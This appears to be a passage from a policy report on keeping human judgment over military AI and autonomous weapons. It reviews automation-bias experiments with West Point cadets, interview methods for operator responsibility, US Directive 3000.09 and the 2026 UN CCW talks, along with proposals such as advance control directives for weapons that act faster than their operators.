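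Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. Those with the least knowledge and experience of AI had about a 20% chance of changing it after advice from the algorithm. The chance rose to 25% for those with a moderate amount, then fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among people who have learned a little about AI but haven't yet learned its limits.

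The survey's main measure, though, counts every change of answer, including changes from a wrong answer to a right one. A low rate of change among experts could therefore mean that they resist bad advice or that they ignore good advice. There is also little data at the upper end of the curve, since only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both questions about AI correctly. The survey is useful evidence that a short course on AI might make operators more willing to follow a machine without making them better at judging it, but it doesn't establish how much teaching would be enough.

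### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the task with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, out of 529 whom the course director had invited. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The researchers counted how often people changed their answer to follow wrong advice from the AI in the easier rounds, where they could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer.

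After adjustment for age, sex and background, the cadets followed wrong advice in about 8% of cases and the civilians in about 18%. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one described as still in testing, and it hardly mattered whether the adviser was human. Among the young civilians, the description of testing made almost no difference.

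The cadets were no better at accepting good advice. In both groups, people failed to follow correct advice from the AI in about 45% of the trials counted. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that some of these people may have been sure of their own answer. Still, the result suggests that training people to reject a machine's bad advice doesn't automatically make them more willing to follow its good advice.

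Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching on AI and on decisions in combat may explain the difference, though they say they can't prove it. There are reasons to doubt this explanation. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the civilians 52%, so many civilians were close to guessing and had more reason to take advice. The analysis adjusts for this, but one short practice session is a rough measure of skill. The civilians also came from nine countries and answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Within the combined sample, knowledge and experience of AI didn't predict who would follow wrong advice, which counts against an explanation based on teaching about AI.

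The 8% for the cadets and the 58% for Holbrook's students aren't directly comparable, because the studies count different things. Holbrook and colleagues counted only the trials in which the robot disagreed. Their participants also couldn't look again, while the cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide. Probably the most useful lesson for designers is that operators have a real chance of catching the machine's mistakes if they can check a target independently. If the machine is their only source, they have to trust it or guess, which is close to the situation Patriot crews were in in 2003.

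None of these participants had spent months with a system that worked nearly every time, as trained crews usually have. Such a crew would know the system better than the cadets did, but might also check it less. The cadets worked alone, with no commander waiting for an answer. To learn how its own crews behave, a program will have to test them on its own system.

### Asking operators whether they felt responsible

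A count of missed errors doesn't show why the operator didn't act on them. She may have lacked information, or she may have seen the problem and felt unable to refuse. SAGAT and workload ratings don't measure whether she was free to decide otherwise.

Devitt proposes to find out by interview. She starts from the critical decision method, in which a researcher takes somebody back through an event and asks about each point where they made a decision. Her extension, CDM-R, adds three groups of questions:

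- Responsibility: at which points did you feel responsible, when precisely did you stop feeling responsible, and how did you work out who or what system was responsible?
- Agency: at which points did you feel free to apply your own considerations, and what affected that feeling?
- Capability: at which points did you feel that you had the skills, knowledge and abilities to make the decision?

Researchers would use these interviews alongside a test of situation awareness. Suppose an officer in an exercise says she felt free to reject targets until a colonel asked why the queue was so long. No display recorded the colonel's question, and a reaction-time log would show only that she got faster. The interview would give the designers something specific to change, such as who can see the queue.

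The method appears to be untested. Devitt proposes the questions but reports no interviews or results, and no later trial seems to have been published. Nobody has shown that two interviewers would reach the same conclusion about an operator, or that her answers predict how she will behave when the machine is wrong.

Devitt wants such a method because she worries about what she calls "cooked apples". After civilians die, militaries often blame a few bad apples, who meant to do wrong. Sometimes they blame "mad apples", who could no longer make sound decisions. Drawing on the political scientist Neta Crawford, Devitt argues that blaming individuals overlooks harm caused by the organisation's own rules and procedures. Good soldiers become cooked apples when a military puts them where they can hardly act on their own judgment, because layers of software push them to comply with the software's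 assessment. Others may then blame them for the outcome, or they may blame themselves.

Kahn and colleagues make a similar point in their research on bias. If standing procedures require soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting mistakes come from senior commanders' decisions, and the individual operator may not be biased. An experiment on individual operators would not detect this cause.

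A possible weakness of the idea is that almost any operator could claim to have been cooked. Devitt's conditions for blame limit this defence, but to apply them investigators need evidence of what the operator could have known and done, not only her account of how she felt.

Operators can feel more or less responsible than they should. Devitt describes moral injury, the lasting distress of people who feel that their conduct in war compromised them ethically, as involving more responsibility than is reasonable for one person in a large system. An operator who had half a second to stop a missile may feel guilty for years, although she could not have stopped it. Devitt also cites an argument that humanlike robots make their users feel less responsible for results and more inclined to use the machine as a scapegoat. If so, giving the software a new voice or face could change an operator's answers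 in a CDM-R interview without changing how much control she has.

People may also misjudge how much a machine has influenced them. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 62 American military cadets worked with an adviser for three months in a command-and-control simulation. The adviser was a robot for 41 cadets and a human for 21. The cadets then faced a war dilemma with five options, which ranged from saving all the civilians and losing all the soldiers (about six million deaths) to saving all the soldiers and losing all the civilians (about four million deaths).

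The adviser first recommended minimising total deaths, and 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer. The share was almost the same for cadets advised by the robot (20 of 41) and by the human (10 of 21). The adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths, and 28 of those 30 changed again. Yet some cadets advised by the robot wrote that they didn't trust a computer's morals, and at each stage cadets said they were just following the adviser in no more than 8% of the explanations. Most gave reasons of their own, such as the lower number of deaths or a soldier's duty to protect civilians.

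This could mean that the cadets thought about the advice and found it persuasive, which is what an adviser is for, or that they changed their answers first and found reasons afterwards. The study can't distinguish between the two. It had no group without advice, so some cadets might have changed their answers just because someone asked them again, and the dilemma has no correct answer against which to count errors. But the study shows why an interview needs a behavioural test beside it. A cadet could sincerely say that the decision was her own, even though she might have given the opposite answer if the adviser had said something else.

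CDM-R is therefore more promising for finding weak points than for proving responsibility. If several officers report that they stopped feeling free when a superior was watching, a team can test them on the same planted errors with and without a superior in the room. Catching a smaller share of the errors with the superior present would confirm that the pressure affects their decisions. If the share stayed the same, the officers would have acted as freely as before despite feeling less free.

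### Target approvals in Gaza

The best-known claim that human approval has become a formality concerns Israel's war in Gaza. Israeli forces used AI systems called Gospel and Lavender to recommend targets and search large databases of suspected combatants. Early press reports claimed that people had only seconds to decide on a strike after Lavender produced a potential target. The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants and said its analysts had to examine each target independently.

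Kahn and colleagues consider the claim about seconds "likely incorrect". They attribute Israel's use of Lavender to the confidence levels commanders accepted under the rules of engagement. They make this point in a footnote, citing a December 2024 Washington Post report, and say the controversy is outside their paper's scope. Their view is a reason to be cautious about the early reports, but it hardly disproves them.

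Outsiders have not been able to verify several facts that would help settle the matter. One is whether the reported seconds were the only human check. A few seconds may be enough to confirm a target that an analyst has studied for an hour, but not if nobody else has reviewed it. Outsiders also can't confirm what the reviewers could see, whether they could look at the underlying intelligence, and how many recommendations they rejected. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the most important human decision was the commanders' choice of how much uncertainty to accept, and a reviewer who approved quickly may have been carrying out that policy. Such a reviewer might be what Devitt calls a cooked apple, but nobody could tell from the approval time alone.

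Other armed forces are under similar pressure to speed up. Kahn and colleagues report that a US Army corps using the Maven Smart System, software that helps to identify targets, needed only twenty people to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than two thousand. During the American war against Iran in 2026, the system reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Commanders might use the time saved to think longer about each target or to attack more targets. Fewer people also see each target before it is attacked, so there are fewer chances to notice that it is the wrong building.

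Rejection counts from a real campaign would still be hard to interpret, because you can't calculate the share of errors an operator caught without knowing which recommendations were wrong. Testers know this in a simulator because they planted the errors, but in a war the evidence may be buried under a collapsed building. Holbrook and colleagues also point out that the record becomes biased if a military assumes that the people it killed were combatants unless someone proves otherwise. An operator who approved every wrong target could then appear to have made no mistakes.

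## What US policy and the UN talks require of human operators

A tester can report that an operator catches 80% of a machine's errors, but someone else has to decide whether that is enough for her to control a weapon. The main US rule is Directive 3000.09. Governments have also discussed a common international rule for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

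### The status of the 2023 directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year. The deadline was 3 September. By early December the Pentagon had apparently published no new version, so the January 2023 text is probably still in force.

The US military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without disclosing the change, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop" and discusses possible future systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

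A defence official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also said the directive guarantees a human "in the loop". That is wrong in the usual sense of the phrase, because the directive sets out how officials may approve weapons that attack without further human intervention. The statement is true only if the loop includes whoever launched the weapon.

The Pentagon also clashed with one of its suppliers, Anthropic, over human control. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes an order that AI vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, would not allow their use in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon rejected these limits on 27 February 2026, and Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing*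 (2026) treats that decision as a sign that the Pentagon will not keep meaningful safeguards. The Pentagon then blacklisted Anthropic as a supply chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*. NSPM-11 now directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on.

Anthropic's condition was stricter than the directive. The government has a reasonable argument that the chain of command should set the rules on the use of force, since a company could change its terms at any time and a competitor might impose none. But without such conditions, more depends on what the directive requires and how strictly officials apply it.

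In June, Senator Ruben Gallego asked the Pentagon how the new version would keep autonomous weapons from killing American troops by mistake, as Patriot did in 2003. He also questioned whether a 90-day deadline leaves time to analyse the risks (Gallego, 2026). Michael Horowitz, whom the Pentagon put in charge of the previous update in 2022, told NOTUS he was less concerned because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons.

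The Pentagon is preparing to field many more unmanned systems. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials want a new unmanned-systems command to begin operating by 1 October 2027.

### The directive's demands and its two reviews

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This requirement applies to the design, so a weapon could meet it even if a particular operator never exercised that judgment. The directive separately requires operators and commanders to act with care and within the law.

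It doesn't define "appropriate", but it does set more specific requirements:

- Testers must check that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. It must complete an attack within the time and area that the commander intended, or else break it off or ask the operator for more input.
- Trained operators must find the interface easy to understand. It must show them the state of the system and give them clear procedures for switching functions on and off.
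- The armed services must provide training, doctrine and procedures, and review them periodically, so that operators know what the weapon's autonomy can and cannot do.
- If the system changes after testing, for example through machine learning, testers must examine it again.

Autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials at two points. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon. They review the design and test plans. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research under secretary, and the officials look for demonstrated results. By then, the interface, training and procedures must have been shown to allow appropriate judgment, and lawyers must have reviewed the weapon.

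Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, are exempt from the two reviews. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed platforms against fast or massed attacks are also exempt, as long as they don't target people. The 2023 version extended this exemption to the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Non-lethal, non-kinetic weapons used against objects, such as some jammers, are exempt too. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need.

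The reviews thus concentrate on the weapons with the least human involvement. That makes sense if a human's approval or veto is effective, but Patriot crews had only a weak veto in 2003, and a Patriot battery defending an air base against missiles would probably qualify for the second exemption. Exempt weapons must still meet the requirements for testing, interfaces and training, but no senior official has to confirm that they do.

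It is hard to tell how often the reviews happen. In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed one, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The Pentagon later declined to say which weapons it had reviewed. A legislative provision summarised by AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, would require the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days and give the reasons and expected duration.

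The 2023 rewrite added a flowchart for officials and a working group to guide programs through the process. Breaking Defense reported that it imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. One open question is whether software counts as a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, argues that people still apply the definition to drones and munitions, although software may soon combine the sensor data, choose the targets and assign a drone to each. If the Pentagon reviewed only the drone, it would miss the software that chooses the targets. The paper calls for the update to cover any software that can select and engage targets once someone activates it.

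### What a human readiness assessment could contribute

No official document appears to link the directive to human readiness levels. The directive's 2023 text came out two and a half years before the Pentagon adopted the scale. NSPM-11 doesn't mention the scale either, although its order for standard methods for testing military AI within 120 days would have been an obvious place to do so.

The two nevertheless overlap. The levels in this table follow the draft HRL standard; the matches are an interpretation.

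| The directive requires | An HRL assessment can supply | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A design that allows appropriate human judgment | Analysis of the operator's decisions (HRL 3) and tests of people making them (HRL 4 to 8) | How much judgment is appropriate |
| Realistic tests against an adaptive enemy | Operators' performance in realistic settings (HRL 6 to 8) | Whether the scenarios include deception, and how reliable the machine is alone |
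| Attacks within the intended time and area | Tests of how operators set limits, answer requests for input and abort (HRL 4 to 8) | Whether the weapon keeps to the limits |
| An interface that trained operators understand | Data on errors, workload and situation awareness (HRL 4 to 8) | Very little |
| Adequate training and procedures | Results of trained users in tests (HRL 6 to 8) and reports of trouble in service (HRL 9) | Whether a given unit has had the training |
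| New tests after a change | Repeated tests with operators, if the program reassesses the system | Which changes are large enough to count |

Other requirements have no real counterpart on the scale. A human systems expert can't replace the lawyers who review the weapon or the senior officials who approve it. The scale also doesn't cover protection against hacking and tampering, except where it affects what operators see. An HRL assessment can't show that the officer who uses the weapon next year will do so with appropriate care.

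The match is closest for the interface. If a team reports that 28 of 30 representative operators aborted an attack within three seconds of deciding to, that is good evidence that the control works. To assess whether the design allows appropriate judgment, the reviewing officials would also want to know how the operators decided, including how long they could look at the target and how many wrong targets they caught. An HRL file might contain all of this, but only if the team had required it at HRL 3.

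Evidence from after fielding may be harder to get. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on three of the ten didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Some of these projects were at an early stage, and the guidelines are a memo that nobody is strictly bound to follow. Still, HRL 9 depends on such monitoring, and the directive's rule on retesting is of little use if nobody notices that a system has changed. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon has also proposed cutting the budget of its operational testing office by two thirds.

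### Deveraux's proposal to look at the whole engagement

The directive covers the development of autonomous weapons in much more detail than their use. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph published in January, Deveraux (2026) argues that this leaves commanders without the guidance they need. He thinks the debate has focused on what an operator can do after activating a weapon. He wants the Pentagon to define appropriate human judgment across the whole engagement process, from planning the mission to investigating what went wrong.

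He argues that a human is always in the loop, because people design the weapon, give it a mission and decide where and when to launch it. He therefore rejects the usual talk of humans in, on or out of the loop. He quotes Joseph Chapa, an Air Force officer who worked on AI ethics, as saying that whether a human is in the loop "depends upon where we draw the loop". The defence official presumably meant the same thing in June.

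Deveraux builds his framework on four "pillars":

- Certification means training and qualifying the people who plan for and use these weapons, with a formal skill code in their personnel records.
- Authority means that a commander must complete certain steps before launch. If a certified staff has properly planned a lawful engagement, Deveraux thinks that this satisfies the requirement for appropriate judgment. He warns against reserving the decision for needlessly senior officers.
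- Restrictions include general limits on targets and situations, but most depend on the mission. Planners would work through a checklist that makes them consider and set those limits.
- Accountability means a duty to report and investigate unintended attacks, with a database of mishaps like the one the military keeps for aviation safety.

He applies these pillars to three missions in which the military has long used weapons with some autonomy: hunting critical targets, stopping incoming missiles and denying ground to an enemy. He classes missile defence as human-machine teaming, not as the use of an autonomous weapon. His precedent for denying ground is the mine, which kills without anyone choosing the victim. The comparison shows that armies have accepted such weapons, but it also helps his opponents, because mines harmed so many civilians that governments restricted them under the CCW.

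The framework covers conditions for a legitimate decision-maker that HRL assessments mostly leave out. It specifies who has authority and what they must do to exercise it, and it gives the decision to people who may have hours to think. It would also catch some faults that the operator at the console could not. Early in the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck a girls' school that they had labelled as a military facility, reportedly using outdated data. A planner with a checklist might have asked how old the data were, which an operator who saw only the label would have had little reason to do.

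Planning can't account for every change after launch, though. A staff can complete every step correctly and still send a weapon to an area that civilians entered ten minutes ago. If certified planning counts as appropriate judgment by definition, nobody has to ask whether the weapon could have let a person check the target again. Deveraux's restrictions might reduce this danger by limiting how long the weapon may search, but each staff would decide how strict to make them.

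His proposal would also change who takes part in human readiness tests. If the important judgments happen in planning, the test team needs to include planners and commanders as representative users and check whether they can predict what the weapon will do in the area they have chosen.

### What the UN talks decided in 2026

Article 36, a British organisation that Richard Moyes helped to found, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the international debate in 2013. Supporters want people to keep enough control over each attack to judge it and answer for it. The United States has resisted the word "control". It argued in a paper for the 2018 talks that machines should carry out the intentions of commanders and operators, and that this doesn't always require more manual control. A missile that steers itself onto a target may do what its user intended more reliably than an unguided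 one. Britain uses the phrase "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website.

In 2023 the CCW's group of governmental experts accepted by consensus that states must, where necessary, limit the types of target, duration, area and scale of a weapon's operation, and train its operators. By May 2025 the chair's working draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", combining "judgement", the term the US uses, with "control", which the US had resisted. The wording may have changed in the following sixteen months of talks.

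The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). The report contains elements for an international instrument but does not settle whether it would be legally binding. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots, asked governments to negotiate a binding protocol from these elements under a one-year mandate.

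After a night of talks that ended on 21 November, the CCW's review conference, which meets every five years, gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, stressed that a binding protocol remains possible (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). She called the mandate a "significant achievement", though the UN secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026.

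LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), drawing on the Guardian, reports that more than 100 states favoured a new treaty, but Russia obstructed stronger limits and the United States did not support binding rules. Ukraine, which uses drones on a huge scale, was among the states that supported or would accept a protocol. The conference decides by consensus, so a few objections blocked the majority.

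The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome. It wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. Stop Killer Robots takes a similar position and would ban weapons that humans cannot meaningfully control. The Red Cross also pointed to an October resolution in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, in which 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument. Fewer states support a treaty, probably in part because "instrument" can also mean a political declaration.

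The debate so far has been about which weapons to prohibit and whether the remaining limits should bind states. None of these positions specifies how many seconds an operator needs, and testers could measure compliance only after someone had turned "context-appropriate" into requirements for a given weapon.

### Sharkey's levels and the purposes of control

Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist who founded the robot arms control committee with Asaro and others, gave a more exact account of control in a 2016 chapter, *Staying in the Loop*. He distinguishes five levels of control by what the human and the program each do. The third column gives the closest US category.

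| Level | Division of the task | Nearest US category | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Direct control or semi-autonomous | Acceptable |
| 2 | The program lists targets and a human chooses among them | Semi-autonomous | Acceptable if the human truly deliberates |
| 3 | The program selects a target and a human must approve it | Semi-autonomous | Unacceptable |
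| 4 | The program selects a target and a human has limited time to veto | Operator-supervised | Unacceptable |
| 5 | The program selects and attacks without a human | Autonomous | Unacceptable |

At Sharkey's first level, the person must be aware of the target area at the time of the attack, take an active part in the decision, have time to think about the target and its surroundings, and be able to stop the attack quickly. Sharkey rejects the third level mainly because he expects automation bias when a program presents a single target for approval. At the fourth level, the lack of time makes this bias worse.

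The experiments on advice partly support him. Participants who could not check a robot's opinion often gave way to it. But the West Point cadets, who could check, seldom followed wrong advice, so an approval at the third level can be a real decision if the operator has another source of information. The second level isn't safe either, because an operator can pick from a list of ten wrong targets without noticing that they are all wrong. The division of the task is therefore only one influence on how well people decide.

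In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control* (2020), the lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini start from three roles for the human. As a fail-safe, the person stops a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians or causing excessive harm. As a bearer of accountability, the person makes it possible to hold somebody legally responsible. As a moral agent, the person ensures that no machine makes the decision to kill.

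Human readiness evidence is more useful for some of these roles than for others. The fail-safe role is a matter of performance, which testers can estimate from the share of planted errors that operators catch. A second machine might therefore do that job better. Accountability also depends on whether the operator had the time, information and freedom to act. Tests can provide evidence about time and information, but investigators would need records and interviews to assess freedom to act. The role of moral agent doesn't depend on performance at all, which is also Asaro's view. Even if a test shows that an operator had ten seconds and a clear picture, it can't show that she considered whether the person in it should die.

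Amoroso and Tamburrini would require Sharkey's first two levels by default and let states agree on exceptions. They would accept only a veto for defensive weapons that fire only at objects, such as interceptors aimed at rockets. That is close to the US exemption for operator-supervised defence, so critics and defenders of US policy largely agree about this case. They disagree about other uses, for which the directive lets senior officials approve weapons at the fourth and fifth levels.

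A Patriot system misidentified a crewed Tornado as a missile, which shows a weakness in the shared exception. Because the exception depends on the type of target, it relies on the weapon to recognise that type and on the crew to notice when it can't.

### A flexible standard or a binding minimum

The United States has defended the word "appropriate" by arguing that no "one-size-fits-all" level of judgment suits every context, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Staff planning a strike on a building can often study the target for a minute, but a crew facing a salvo of missiles can't spend that long on each one. Fixed rules may also become outdated, and Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that this could happen to a policy on this technology within six months. A rule that required human approval for every target could do harm if people were satisfied with an operator who approved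 each one in two seconds.

Nobody can clearly fail a standard that sets no minimum. "Appropriate" could become as meaningless as Patriot's requirement of "positive human control", particularly because the people who apply it belong to the organisation that wants the weapon. A flexible standard might still work if programs had to publish the level of judgment they chose and their reasons for it, or at least give both to an independent reviewer.

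The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to make the American standard more specific in its draft defence bill of June 2026. The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", but requires that operators be able to supervise the weapon, intervene or end an attack, and take manual control through a fail-safe. The weapon would have to give them adequate monitoring data and keep records of how it selected targets. The draft would also write the directive's reviews into law and set up a repository of failures and near misses, similar to Deveraux's mishap database. It sets no thresholds, so a program could meet the intervention requirement even if operators rarely had time to intervene.

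Supporters of a treaty want a minimum requirement that no government can waive when it is in a hurry. If both sides in a war have promised to keep a person in the decision, neither has to speed up just because it expects the other to. In News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the UN human rights office says that weapons targeting people could spread to armed groups and criminals unless states prohibit them. A common rule would also give outsiders a standard for judging a military's practice, which they lacked when they tried to assess the approvals in Gaza.

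Opponents of a treaty reply that rivals may not comply. Bondar and Mande say that Russia is already fielding autonomous drones in Ukraine and learning from every engagement, and that caution by others is "not a neutral posture". Compliance would also be hard to verify, because an inspector who examines a drone can't tell whether its users will approve each attack or merely supervise. The difference may be a software setting. These are serious objections to relying on a treaty for security, but weaker objections to having one, since states accept distinction and proportionality as binding even though they are also hard to verify during a war.

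Even if every state accepted a minimum, much of the disagreement would remain, because states would still have to decide what the minimum covers. A rule that requires certain steps, such as human approval of each target, is easy to write, but operators can easily follow it without thinking. States could instead require that operators have the time, the information and a workable means to refuse, and testers could check this with the methods of a human readiness assessment. States would then have to agree on how many of the errors planted in a test an operator must catch, and on who may see the results. A military would be reluctant to share the results, since an enemy who knew which errors its operators missed could try to cause them.

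## Deciding in advance for weapons faster than their operators

Some attacks come too fast, or involve too many targets, for anyone to judge each one. Very slow weapons raise a similar problem. The supervisor of an underwater vehicle that patrols for weeks at a few knots has almost nothing to watch, and may be out of contact with it when something happens. Several researchers have therefore asked whether a person can make the decision before launch.

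### The advance control directive

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes that a commander make decisions about an autonomous weapon in advance, much as a patient does with an advance care directive. These directives appeared in the 1970s so that patients could refuse treatments such as tube feeding before they became too ill to speak for themselves. A patient discusses her values and the likely treatments with experts and records her wishes, and doctors act on them later. Devitt points out that people can feel responsible for the results of a decision long after making it, as a gardener does for a harvest six months after planting.

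Preparing and using an "advance control directive" would take roughly these steps:

1. Staff gather what they know about their own forces, the enemy, the weather and the terrain, and build a digital model of the area.
2. The commander runs the weapon through many simulated scenarios with lawyers, engineers, decision scientists and people with operational experience. They slow a fast weapon down so that they can work through each of its choices, and speed a slow one up so that weeks of patrol become events a person can follow.
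3. The team writes down what the weapon may do, what triggers each action, and what it must not do. It also has to consider inaction, such as whether a vessel on a secret patrol should help a stranded boat and reveal its position.
4. The commander signs.
5. In the field, the weapon compares its sensor data with the scenarios in the directive and acts within the limits. It keeps a record, which the commander receives once communications resume.

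The directive would describe the weapon's weaknesses, the conditions it is suited to, the missions the commander authorises, the legal obligations, and the commander's own goals and attitude to risk. It would also state that the manufacturer is responsible for the functions it designed and the commander for the behaviour he or she authorised, while soldiers near the weapon might have a duty to watch it and intervene. The officer who signs the directive needs to know the weapon intimately. Devitt suggests, more tentatively, that the next commander up should understand the directive and accept ultimate responsibility.

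Signing a directive would not be enough by itself. Medical directives carry more legal weight when the patient was well informed and had sustained conversations with experts, and less when she discussed the matter only once. Similarly, Devitt thinks a commander who received only the facts that suited somebody's agenda has not really decided. Of the conditions for a legitimate decision-maker, the directive mainly provides time, while the commander's information and freedom still depend on how the staff prepare it.

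Devitt acknowledges the medical model's poor record. Directives have helped some patients, including people with dementia, but considerable evidence shows no link between them and the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and no conversation covers every combination of illness and treatment. She replies that a machine is easier to plan for because engineers can restrict what it does and it can't change its mind. That inability is also a drawback, because situations sometimes require a change of mind. Unlike a patient, who accepts risks to her own body, a commander accepts risks on behalf of strangers.

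This method is still only a proposal. Devitt sets no legal or operational limits and reports no trial. She illustrates the idea with Australia's existing weapons controls, but notes that Australia has not committed to it.

### Eight boats at forty knots

Suppose an uncrewed vessel guards a harbour against explosive drone boats. At 40 knots, a boat covers the last 2 kilometres in about 97 seconds. If eight attack together, a single operator has about 12 seconds for each.

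The commander and her team therefore simulate the attack at one-eighth speed, which stretches it to about 13 minutes and lets them stop to discuss each boat. In one run, the vessel fires on a fishing skiff that is racing home ahead of a storm at 28 knots. They raise the minimum speed for a target and add a check for people on board. The directive that she signs at 1 a.m. allows the vessel to fire:

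- only inside an area of sea that the port authority has closed to traffic;
- only between 2 and 6 a.m., after which it switches its weapon off;
- only at boats shorter than 10 metres that approach the harbour at more than 35 knots, with no sign of people on the thermal camera;
- at no more than twelve boats, after which it needs new permission.

A watch officer on shore can suspend the directive at any time. At 3:30 a.m. a small rescue launch crosses the closed area at 38 knots on its way to a burning ferry, and spray hides its crew from the thermal camera. The launch fits the directive's description of a target, although nobody who wrote the directive would have wanted the vessel to fire at it.

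### Extending the user's will

Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, argues that a weapon can be under meaningful human control even when nobody can reach it. He compares such a weapon to a thermostat. Someone who sets an office to 72°F controls the temperature, though the thermostat determines when the heating comes on. A weapon likewise extends its user's will if the user understands it well enough to foresee what it will do and restricts it accordingly.

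Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A competent user keeps it away from farms and building sites, or launches it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out. The user can also choose which sensors must agree before it fires, or have it switch itself off after an hour. Wood borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the machine carries them out. He thinks control requires people only in the policy loop. A rule requiring live control of every attack would also ban anti-missile systems that armed forces have used for decades.

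Wood contrasts such weapons with systems to which people "offload" their will. An officer who approves whatever the targeting software recommends is in the firing loop but may have stopped deciding. On this view, the commander who planned the harbour's defence has more control than an operator who approves each strike in two seconds. That seems right if she did the planning herself. If she merely signed limits that software proposed, she offloaded her will too.

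A user can also have control in Wood's sense and still make a terrible decision. He says that a person who fires blindly into the air still controls the gun, though in a criminally negligent way. If the anti-tank weapon hits a bulldozer because its user took a known risk, the user still had control of it. His argument is therefore more useful for identifying who is responsible than for showing that a launch was justified. He also assumes that militaries act in good faith, and he excludes weapons that keep learning in the field, because users can't foresee what those weapons will do.

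### Changing who does what during a mission

van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, would not settle everything beforehand. Their principle is that people make all the moral decisions, meaning decisions that affect values such as life, safety and privacy, while machines may only carry them out. People who decide early have more time to think, but their picture of the situation is less accurate. People who decide in the moment have the opposite problem. The researchers would therefore settle as much as possible in advance and leave room for late adjustments.

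The division of tasks would also change when circumstances demand it. If a single boat approached the harbour slowly, the vessel could steer itself into position and leave the decision to fire to the watch officer. If eight boats approached fast, the vessel would act under the directive. Van Diggelen and colleagues warn that a handover must not give a person an impossible task, as a self-driving car would if it suddenly returned control to its driver in difficult traffic. The rule for changing the division has to guarantee the watch officer enough time and information, or she becomes what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

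It is harder to say when a machine stops carrying out a decision and starts making one. In Van Diggelen and colleagues' examples, a guided torpedo only carries out a decision that people made at launch. A naval mine that explodes when it recognises the sound of a certain ship has a little more latitude, and a vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat has more still. They leave the boundary to expert judgment, but they also rule out any autonomous behaviour that influences the outcome of a moral decision. Taken literally, this would forbid the harbour vessel and even a display that labels contacts as hostile, while a looser reading would leave nearly every difficult case to the experts.

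### People as handlers

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, suggests that soldiers treat AI systems somewhat like combat dogs when nobody can fully explain how the systems work. A handler can't explain what goes on in the dog's head, but knows from long experience with it when it is likely to misbehave.

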